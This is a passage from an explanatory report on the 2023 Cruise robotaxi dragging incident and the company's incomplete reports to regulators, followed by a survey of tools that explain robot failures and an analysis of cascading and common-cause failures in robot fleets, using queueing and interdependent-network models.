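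| 1.83 | The car moved off with her underneath | Began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | She was still under the car | Noticed that one wheel was turning differently and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest | Had neither classified nor tracked her since the impact |

The first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds, so a timing error of that length between the wheel data and the planner's log could have hidden it or reversed the apparent order of the stop and the decision to move. The published account leaves some details unresolved. Koopman notes that Exponent's figures for when the Nissan stopped range from 0.2 seconds before the robotaxi's impact to 0.4 seconds after it. Witness evidence also conflicts with the video. According to an interviewer's notes, a remote assistance operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", meaning the robotaxi. Exponent found that she had tumbled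 over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed face down on the road. The operator may have been describing the wrong car, but Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the operators.

The robotaxi's software had correctly detected the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its planning didn't consider what such a collision might do. Once she was on the Nissan, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her.

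At the moment of impact, the robotaxi's own body hid most of the woman from the lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) that the collision software relied on. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had registered a frontal impact with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and kept the car there.

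The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not act on this. Her body's resistance made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because the software eventually treated the slip as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

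### Which changes would have prevented the dragging?

According to Exponent, failing to recognise the pedestrian as a person did not cause the robotaxi to drag her after the impact. Her position mattered to how Cruise's collision software responded, but a correct label wouldn't have changed the response, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle or similarly large as a possible person. The table sets out this change and others.

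| One thing changed | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan stops in time | No collision with the robotaxi | Sequence of events |
| The robotaxi requests braking as the pedestrian lands | No contact | Exponent's stopping-distance calculation |
| The software labels her correctly but still places her at the side | The car still drags her | Cruise's collision rules, as Exponent describes them |
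| The software places the impact at the front | Emergency stop, no dragging | The same rules |
| The map shows the lane edge correctly | The car probably stays where it is | Inferred from Exponent's account of the map error |
| The car waits for remote assistance after an impact | Probably no dragging | Inferred from Koopman's timeline |

The calculation behind the second row doesn't depend on how anybody would have reacted, because the Nissan had already thrown the pedestrian. Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, but it did so 0.53 seconds too late. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline, yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi's collision with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first impact. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation,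 although the blacked-out parts may contain an explanation.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. The two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart, and Exponent allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to brake. Koopman objects that the industry keeps changing the standard of comparison. It promises reactions faster than a person's, he argues, so it can't use human reaction times to excuse a car that brakes late. The comparison with a human driver counts against Cruise on the dragging, because Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

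Koopman also criticizes the robotaxi's earlier behavior. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down. Slowing down would have left the robotaxi further back when she fell, but it is harder to say whether this would have changed the outcome, because a change that early gives everyone more time to behave differently.

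On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. This claim covers only the last part of the crash, because the recall concerned behaviour after a collision. It didn't address the late braking or the acceleration towards someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and closed it in January 2025, partly because Cruise had stopped operating.

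### How the dragging disappeared from the official account

Cruise received evidence of the dragging quickly but in pieces. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving. According to the interviewer's notes, one operator later described seeing and hearing the bumps, but nobody from the company interviewed these operators until 10 October. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and uploaded the pictures by 2:23 a.m. The 14-second video managers were watching ended before the car moved again.

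A 45-second video of the whole incident was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had finished uploading all the car's other data. Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, had already worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and he told colleagues in an online incident channel at 3:45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been told by the end of the morning.

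Cruise's managers were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Well into the afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. In their notes for the meeting with NHTSA, the managers called the car's further movement the "biggest issue candidly". They planned to play the full video and answer questions. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, the part of the video showing the dragging didn't play, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

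NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later, Cruise filed its compulsory one-day report on a form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The narrative ended at the collision and left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging, but the deputy general counsel, one of the people who had to approve the draft, did. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident or on the pedestrian. Someone answered no, meaning there was no update on her medical condition, but the paralegal took the answer to cover both questions and filed the same narrative again. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

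California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, maintains that Cruise never showed it the dragging. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting remembered playing the full video, but a forensic examination of Wood's computer couldn't establish whether they had. Quinn Emanuel, which didn't interview the regulators, thought it likely that Cruise had played the full video but that connection problems had kept the regulators from seeing the end.

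Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But Cruise later admitted, in November 2024, a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case on condition that it complied with the agreement. Cruise also paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million that year.

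NHTSA had a recording of the dragging before it had a written report that omitted the dragging. Anyone judging a review should check its narrative against the data, especially for the minutes after the first impact.

### One root cause, or the controls around the machine

In a traditional root cause analysis, investigators work backwards by asking why. The car dragged the pedestrian because it pulled over. It pulled over because its software inferred that something had hit its side, and the software made that inference because the car's sensors could barely detect her. Investigators have to decide where to stop, and they tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix. Exponent wrote that the incident was too complex for a single root cause. It still named a root cause for the car's second movement, the mistaken inference of a side impact, and listed the map error as a contributing factor.

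That answer was enough to design a software update, but it doesn't explain why the company had a car that could run someone over, stop, and start moving again a twentieth of a second later, or why the company's reports left out the dragging.

STAMP, an accident model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators are all controllers. Each acts on something, receives feedback about it, and relies on a picture of its current state. An accident can follow when that picture is wrong, even if every component works as designed. STAMP fits this case well because Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed.

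CAST is Leveson's procedure for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. Investigators collect the facts and draw the control structure. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. The findings of Exponent, Koopman and Quinn Emanuel together provide most of the information a CAST analysis needs, although neither Exponent nor Koopman used the procedure.

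| Controller | What it was responsible for | What it wrongly believed or did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Collision software | Whether the car moved after an impact | Believed that the impact was at the side and that the car still had to leave its lane |
| Remote assistance | Helping the car and reporting what had happened | Connected after the car had begun to move, and rated the crash as minor |
| Crisis team | Finding out what had happened | Relied at first on a video that ended too early, and did not ask the remote operators |
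| Paralegal | The written reports to NHTSA | Did not know about the dragging |
| Senior managers | Whether the rest of the fleet kept driving | Regarded the crash as an extremely rare "edge case" |
| Regulators | Whether Cruise could continue to operate | Depended on Cruise to point out what mattered |

The software and the crisis team both acted on outdated information when better information was available, to the software in the side camera's images and to the team in the contractor's photographs. Investigators looking for a single root cause would probably have missed this similarity, because they would have treated the crash and the reporting as separate problems.

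An analyst using CAST would also ask why Cruise designed the car to pull over so quickly. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. If so, adding another rule about side impacts wouldn't remove that pressure. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if they block the road, and that handovers between remote staff and the crisis team follow a script. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve every accident report.

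CAST also has weaknesses. It produces long lists without measuring how much each item mattered, and it relies on people being willing to talk. With hindsight, almost any missing message can look like a cause. Counterfactual tests are better for studying the seconds in which the machine acted, because reviewers can check the answer. Reviewers can't rerun the company's earlier design decisions or its reporting afterwards, so CAST's questions are the better guide there. I would be wary of any review that used only one of the two methods.

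### Models that explain failures

Two firms worked on this crash review, which by Quinn Emanuel's count involved 88 interviewees and more than 205,000 documents. Such a thorough review is impractical for every minor failure, such as a dropped parcel, so researchers have built models that generate explanations of a robot's failure from its video and logs.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes one of the earliest systems that use a language model to explain robot failures. The system turns images, sound and the robot's own readings into a written summary of the task, then uses the model to check whether each step achieved its goal and, if not, to explain why. The researchers tested it on about 100 simulated failures and 30 failures of a real robot arm, and had people judge whether the explanations were correct.

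Later work trains vision-language models directly on failures. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) deliberately spoils successful simulated tasks, for example by shifting the gripper or leaving out a step, to produce thousands of failures with known causes. The resulting model scored about 10% higher on average than GPT-4o, a leading general model at the time. *RoboFAC* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,440 failed attempts, both simulated and real, and reports a 34% lead over GPT-4o. When its model suggested corrections to a robot carrying out four real tasks, success rose by 29% on average, relative to the robot's original rate. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 22.6% for three VLAs in simulation. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the leads over it are weak evidence of how these systems would compare with current models.

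Better performance is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but a useful explanation need not identify the cause. "The gripper closed too far to the left" describes what went wrong and may be all the robot needs to try again. The cause could be a badly calibrated camera, a late message or the policy itself, and the video may look the same in each case. The tests are also weighted towards faults that researchers know how to create, so a model that learns to recognise a shifted gripper may still miss a fault nobody has thought of.

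A generated explanation can sound plausible and still miss the cause of an incident. From the video of the Cruise crash, a model might well generate the explanation that the car failed to recognise the pedestrian. But a correct label wouldn't have prevented the dragging, and the map error doesn't appear in any image. Reviewers should treat a generated explanation as a suggestion about what to change in the next simulation. If that change doesn't affect the outcome, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

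### Records built for reconstruction

Another approach is to make the robot document its decisions as it makes them. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a record called TRACE, which links each decision to the sensor readings behind it, the alternatives the robot considered, and the conditions that would have changed its choice. In one example, a warehouse robot stops because a pedestrian is 1.5 metres away. The record also shows that the robot would only have slowed down if the pedestrian had been at least 2 metres away.

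Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot, which is 50 seconds of operation at ten decisions a second. Temel reports that 98.1% of the decisions could be reconstructed, but also that 23 of the 500 could not, which would make the figure 95.4%. Temel chose the simulation's fault rates, so either figure partly reflects those choices. Temel also estimated the competing methods' scores from their design, without running them.

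The larger problem is that the score doesn't measure whether the logged reason was based on accurate information. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason. A TRACE record of the Cruise crash could have read "side impact, so pull over" and scored perfectly. The record would still have been valuable, because it would have shown reviewers that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. TRACE also needs software that produces a list of objects and a set of candidate actions, and many VLAs don't produce these.

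### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several machines or programs contribute to an accident, each owner has a reason to blame the others. AUDITA, the system that Du and Chen propose, requires every agent to sign its messages and to list the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, it first sets aside commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and checks the answer by replay. Each message in that set receives a degree of responsibility

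$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where |X| is the number of messages removed and |W| the number of others that have to be held fixed for the test to work.

Suppose a worker's hand is on a conveyor when two robots each send a command that is enough on its own to start it. The conveyor would still start if only one command were removed, so a method that tests one message at a time finds that neither command was a cause. AUDITA removes both together, so |X| is 2, |W| is 0, and each command scores one half. It separately checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance, so an agent can be a cause of the harm without being at fault.

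Du and Chen tested AUDITA on language models solving school mathematics problems together and on a simulated facility with several robots. AUDITA's error in assigning responsibility was 0.17 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.59 for a language model asked to name the culprit. They based the facility's accident patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents, and AUDITA made no errors on the main set of patterns. The correct answers used AUDITA's definition of responsibility, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the definition correctly, but an engineer or a court might not accept that definition.

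One test used 300 simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible. AUDITA identified no responsible agent, while the language models named one every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

AUDITA's advantage depends on being able to replay events. On 184 logs that could not be replayed, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, while language models scored between 41% and 51%. The method also assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, which is false when one robot blocks another's path. The search is also slow. Each additional candidate message doubles the work, so a one-second search can handle only about eight.

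| Tool | Tested in simulation | Tested on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | About 100 failures | 30 failures of one robot arm |
| AHA | Yes, including all its training failures | Recorded failures of a robot arm |
| RoboFAC | Yes | Recorded failures and four live tasks |
| TRACE (Temel) | 500 decisions | No |
| AUDITA (Du and Chen) | More than 1,000 incidents | No |

None of these tests took place in a working commercial fleet. AUDITA would also have had little data to analyze from the incident on 2 October 2023, because neither the Nissan's driver nor the pedestrian was sending signed messages. Its treatment of shared causes is more promising for incidents within one operator's fleet, where the machines exchange messages and one bad command can reach many of them.

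## How one failure spreads to other machines and systems

A cascading failure occurs when one failure triggers others in connected machines or systems. In a common-cause failure, several machines fail because of something they share, such as a software version or a cloud service, and would fail even if they had no effect on each other. Both appear in a fleet's log as a burst of failures. A reviewer who mistakes one for the other may choose a repair that does nothing.

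### Telling a cascade from a common cause

A warehouse fire in July 2021 is a fairly clear example of a cascade. Ocado, a British online grocery company, uses robots that drive across the top of a large storage grid. Three of these robots collided and started a fire at its Erith warehouse, near London, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building. The site stopped for about two days, and other Ocado sites took over some of its orders. If Ocado's account is right, the collision led to the evacuation and the shutdown, but Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reports that the fire brigade was still calling the cause unclear.

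Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, and nobody was hurt. A reviewer who had only the times of the crashes could mistake them for a cascade. NTSB Reports (2025) is an unofficial website that republishes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the site, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58 and found none. The crane went up on the route between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. One drone left the depot at 09:47:24, and its data stopped at 09:49:03. Another left at 09:56:25 and lost contact at 09:58:08, according to the NTSB Reports entry on that aircraft.

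One way to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure is to ask whether the later failure would still have happened without the earlier one. In Tolleson, the second drone would probably have hit the crane anyway, because both drones relied on the same outdated scan. The crane might have moved by then if its operator had not stopped work to assess the first strike, but the first drone did not put the crane in the way. The two strikes were therefore a common-cause failure, although they came nine minutes apart.

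| | Cascade | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| What connects the failures | One machine affects the next, through a collision, a message, a blocked path or extra load | The machines share software, a map, a supplier, a service or a location |
| Timing | Each failure follows the one that triggered it | Machines fail when they meet the cause, which may be all at once or hours apart |
| If the earliest failure had not happened | The later ones disappear | The others still happen |
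| Remedy | Break the link between machines | Repair the shared part, or stop sharing it |

Timestamps can also hide how a failure spread. A faulty message can pass through twenty robots in less than a second, and if their clocks disagree by more than that, the log will list the twenty failures in no meaningful order. Reviewers therefore need the messages the robots exchanged, their positions and their software versions as well as the times.

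The average number of machines per event also doesn't show whether a failure spread between machines or they all failed from a shared cause. Suppose a log contains 19 isolated failures and one burst of 81, an average of five machines per event. If one bad update stopped those 81 robots, keeping them further apart would not have helped. An analyst relying on the average could still conclude that a typical failure spreads to four more machines, and spend a year increasing the distance between robots.

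### Shared software, maps and obstacle data

Software is the most obvious thing a fleet shares. In December 2024, two Amazon drones of the model that later hit the crane crashed during testing in Oregon. Their lidar sensors mistook rain for the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). NTSB investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Every drone with that update had the same weakness, even though each had its own lidar.

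Reliability engineers often describe such failures with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each machine's failures comes from a cause that stops every machine at once. If a machine fails at a rate λ of 0.001 per hour and β is 5%, the rate of shared failures is

$$\lambda_{\text{shared}} = \beta\lambda = 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005 \text{ per hour}$$

or one every 20,000 hours. For a fleet that never stops, this is about 2.3 years. Over that period, 600 robots would have about 11,400 failures of their own and one that stopped them all. Adding robots doesn't make the shared failure more frequent in this model, but it does increase the number that stop together.

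The model also shows why a backup robot with the same software gives less protection than it seems to. The chance that a shared cause stops both robots is one in 20,000, about 55 times the chance that they fail separately in the same hour, which is a little under one in a million.

Operators will find β hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Even if a fleet averages one shared failure every 20,000 hours, it has about a 65% chance of running for a full year without one. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, since a bad update tends to cause failures soon after it is installed or the first time the machines operate in rain.

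The Tolleson case shows how noticing a failure can limit the damage from a shared cause. Amazon lost data from one drone more than seven minutes before the other departed. The NTSB's account gives no time at which Amazon's staff noticed the loss, so it is unclear whether they missed it or had no rule for holding the next flight. The earlier drone's flight data end with it level at about 200 feet, roughly 150 feet west of the crane, which looks like an ordinary flight that stopped transmitting. But staff didn't need to know about the crane to hold the next flight, because an unexplained loss of contact on a route is already a good reason to keep other drones off it for a few minutes.

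### Cloud services and phone networks

Most automated vehicles use phone networks to contact remote staff, receive road conditions or update their maps (Goodall, 2024). Goodall's paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, is about how a government could deliberately stop automated traffic, but accidents could have the same effects. For example, a car may refuse to enter a road that its map provider has marked as closed, whatever its own sensors detect. If the provider marked a road as closed by mistake, it could turn back every car that uses the map.

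In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival elsewhere in the city had limited wireless bandwidth and delayed its connection to the cars. Outsiders could not easily check this because the connection logs belonged to Cruise. Coco said a "deployment error" sent its delivery robots along the same Chicago pavement. That error probably also began outside the robots, although the company's phrase doesn't identify the system at fault.

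A network failure can look like a cascade if machines lose contact one after another as they drive into an area with poor coverage. Plotting the failures on a map usually helps to distinguish the two. If the failures cluster around a phone mast and include robots that never came near each other, the network is the more likely cause. Reviewers also need the server's connection records, since a robot that has lost its link can't report the loss until later.

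### When everyone needs help at once

Remote assistance connects machines that may be kilometres apart, because they wait for the same staff. Operators can use the Erlang C formula from call centres to estimate how many people they need, as Goodall explains. If requests keep an average of A people busy and N people are on duty, the chance that a new request has to wait is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\,\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\,\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

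The fleet of 600 robots sends ten requests a minute in total. If each takes one minute to answer, an average of ten people are busy. With 14 on duty, about 17% of requests have to wait, which most operators would probably accept.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that N is larger than A. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) also assumes independent arrivals when it estimates how many remote supervisors a fleet of automated cars would need on motorway slip roads. Requests stop being independent during a power cut or a street festival. If all 600 robots ask for help at once, 14 people need 43 minutes to answer them.

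Suppose the operator has planned for trouble and has enough staff to answer 40 requests a minute, but 60 arrive. Twenty more robots join the queue every minute, so after 15 minutes

$$(60 - 40) \times 15 = 300$$

robots are waiting, and a new request has to wait 300/40 = 7.5 minutes.

That calculation treats the supply of requests as endless. In practice a robot that is already waiting usually has no reason to send another request, so the arrival rate falls as more of the fleet stops. If the fleet has F robots, q of them are waiting for an answer, and each of the others asks at a rate r, the queue grows at

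$$\frac{dq}{dt} = r(F - q) - 40$$

If 600 robots send 60 requests a minute, each sends one every ten minutes, so r is 0.1 per minute. The queue then levels off at 200 robots. If a fleet of 3,000 sends the same 60 requests a minute, each robot sends one every 50 minutes and the queue levels off at 1,000.

| Minutes since the surge began | Waiting, endless requests | Waiting, fleet of 3,000 | Waiting, fleet of 600 |
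|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 259 | 155 |
| 30 | 600 | 451 | 190 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 699 | 200 |

After an hour, the simple model predicts twice as many waiting robots as the smaller fleet owns, which is impossible. The queue does have a limit, but it stops growing only once a third of the fleet has stopped working. In the fleet of 3,000, a new request eventually waits 25 minutes. If software repeats unanswered requests, the queue has no limit unless the server recognises the duplicates.

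Real staffing figures are scarce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of the 70 belong to a team that handles emergencies. If an average request took five minutes, as Goodall assumes, 70 people could answer 14 a minute, and if 700 cars requested help at once, the last would wait 50 minutes. Waymo's requests may be much shorter. Markey (2026), a US senator, questioned seven companies about their remote staff and reported that they refused to disclose how often those staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate the normal load.

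Goodall also applies the calculation to the whole United States. If every car there drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, about 19,000 remote operators working shifts could support them all. But if every car on the road in Boston needed a remote driver at once, that city alone would need 147,000. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 test results, so the estimate of 19,000 operators is dated, but cars that needed help less often would widen the gap between normal demand and a surge.

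### Machines that block each other

A stopped machine can block others. At a public hearing in March 2026, Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described lines of robotaxis in which one car can't determine what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo has confirmed a small case of robotaxis obstructing each other. Two of its empty cars touched at low speed while turning in a congested dead-end street, and staff had to drive them back to the depot, as California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* reports.

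The number of failures that one failure triggers, on average, largely determines how far such a cascade goes. If each failure triggers 0.8 others, those trigger 0.64 more, and so on, so the expected total is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

If each failure triggers an average of 0.9 others, the expected total is ten failures, including the first. At an average of 0.95, it is 20. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and the cascade may continue until no machines are left to fail. Individual cascades also vary widely in size. At an average of 0.8, the expected total is five, but if the number triggered by each failure follows a Poisson distribution, 45% of initial failures trigger nothing and the standard deviation of the total is ten. An operator could therefore see dozens of harmless stops before one blocks a district.

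This formula is a good reason to work on the links between machines. Halving the number of initial failures halves the total, but halving the number of further failures each one triggers, from 0.8 to 0.4, cuts the total by two thirds, from five to 1.7. On a street, the number triggered depends on the surroundings. A stopped car can trap everything behind it on a narrow street but may delay nobody on a wide road.

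The failures of Waymo's cars at San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 had a common cause and probably also cascaded. *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026), a memorandum from the head of the county transportation authority, summarises a letter that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent to the state afterwards. The cars obstructed traffic despite advance coordination, and some needed towing because their batteries had run down. The letter, as KQED quotes it, describes cars struggling with the growing crowds before the show and immobilised in traffic lanes by the end, with the city's shuttle buses trapped in the jam. More than 30 Waymos were also stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked parking for hours.

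The crowd and the traffic were a common cause of the cars' failures. The cars then made the problem worse for each other and everyone else by standing in the lanes, and the wait caused another kind of failure. Waymo said the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). A car delayed by traffic can drive away when the road clears, but one with a flat battery stays until a tow truck reaches it, possibly through the same jam.

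Opinions differ on how much of that evening's traffic to blame on the robotaxis. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* quotes a statement from the mayor that more than 100,000 people were in the area. Streetsblog SF's opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026) mostly blames poor public transport, although it also criticises Waymo. So large a crowd would have caused long delays even without robotaxis, but it explains the towing less well. A reviewer would need a list of when and where each Waymo stopped and what was in front of it. They could then separate the cars that stopped for the crowd from those that stopped behind another stationary Waymo, which are part of the cascade.

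### Damage outside the fleet

The people and services that a stranded fleet obstructs usually have no connection to its operator. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews by driving into active emergency scenes or blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters (*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). The announcement named no company or incident, so outsiders can't easily check the pattern. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported a specific case in which stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

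In its letter to the industry, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Emergencies can also have the same cause as a stranded fleet. A power cut or a large crowd can stop the robots and increase the number of people who need an ambulance, so the robots obstruct the roads most when more ambulances need to get through.

Warehouses can put a similar load on emergency services. The Erith fire occupied 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, and took more than 13 hours to bring under control. Those crews were unavailable for other calls for at least part of that time.

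As with the passengers who fell in the Tallinn bus, most of this damage does not appear in the operator's log. The dispatcher's records show when a delayed ambulance arrived, and the hospital's records show how the delay affected the patient. Anyone reviewing a long stoppage should therefore routinely ask the fire, ambulance and bus services for their records.

### Networks that depend on each other

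The best-known theory of how failures spread between systems comes from physics. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and each depends on the other. The links within each network are random. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

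The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail. Their partners in B fail too, which cuts other B nodes off from the main body of B. Those nodes stop working and take their partners in A with them. This breaks up A further, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail. If a share p of the nodes survives the initial failure and each node has k links on average, the share P still working at the end satisfies

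$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

The equation for a single network is the same but without the square, which appears because a node has to stay connected in both networks. With four links per node, the two equations give very different results once enough nodes have failed.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
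| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | None |

The interdependent networks collapse completely when the share of nodes that initially fail rises from 38% to 40%. The critical value of p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, is 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Here k is 4, so the critical value is about 0.61, and just above it 31% of the nodes still work. A single network declines smoothly and doesn't break up until 75% of its nodes have failed. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

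Abrupt collapse is worrying for anyone who monitors a fleet because the numbers just before it don't look dire. An operator whose systems behaved this way could lose 30% of its nodes and still see more than half working, but losing another 10% would bring everything down.

Robot fleets fit the assumptions only in part. Robots depend on phone networks, cloud services and people, and some of this dependence is mutual. Goodall notes that cars collect the data that keep their shared maps up to date, so when fewer cars are driving, the map gets older for all of them. Stranded cars can also delay the crews who come to recover them. But a phone mast doesn't stop working when a robot fails, and a delivery robot doesn't need a connection to most of the other robots. Its fleet is closer to a star network with a cloud service at the centre. All the robots can stop if that service fails, whereas losing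 one robot hardly affects the others, and there is no threshold in between.

The model also leaves out time and repairs. A robot can recover when somebody answers its request, and how bad a stoppage gets depends largely on how quickly this happens. The sharp threshold applies to infinitely large networks. In a fleet of a few hundred robots it would be blurred, and near the threshold, collapse or survival would depend on chance. For these reasons, the 2.4554 figure is not a sound basis for setting staffing levels.

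The effect of weakening the dependence applies better to robots. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, explains that isolated networks break down gradually and interdependent ones abruptly. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites a study by Parshani, Buldyrev and a colleague in which reducing the strength of the coupling made the abrupt collapse gradual. For a robot, weaker coupling means being able to act sensibly when the cloud service or the remote staff don't respond.

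### What it costs to limit the spread

Isolation means dividing a fleet or a building so that a failure stays in one part. At Erith, the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, which Ocado credits to its fire measures. It had added many of them after a safety review in 2019. Earlier that year, a fire had damaged its Andover warehouse so badly that it needed a total rebuild, according to Reuters. The difference is large enough to suggest that the measures helped, although two fires are not a controlled comparison.

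Isolating parts of a system prevents them from sharing spare capacity. Suppose requests keep an average of 100 remote staff busy. A common rule of thumb is to add two standard deviations to the average, here 100 + 2 × 10, so the operator needs 120 people. If it splits them into four independent teams, one per district, each with an average of 25 people busy, each team needs 25 + 2 × 5, or 35 people, for a total of 140. The separate teams require 20 more people, but they keep a surge in one district from delaying the other three.

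Staged updates limit shared software failures by sending a new version to a few machines first. They work well for faults that appear quickly. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 robot-hours, six robots running for a day have only a 13% chance of revealing it, while 60 robots running for two days have a 94% chance. The early group should also include the places and weather that the fleet will meet, because an update that makes lidar sensitive to rain could run without trouble for any number of dry days in Arizona. Staging also delays repairs. If the new version corrects a dangerous fault, most of the fleet keeps that fault during the early stages, so an operator has to weigh it against the risk that the update introduces a new one.

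Extra staff, vehicles or sites can absorb a surge, but they stand idle most of the time. Answering 60 requests a minute instead of 40 takes 50% more staff. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how many staff a remote support centre needs when tasks arrive in large batches. Their batches come from a single car that sends staff many possible situations in advance, but requests with a shared cause also arrive together. If requests arrive singly and keep an average of ten people busy, staffing two standard deviations above that average takes about 17 people. If the same requests arrive in batches of 20, with varying answer times, it takes about 31.

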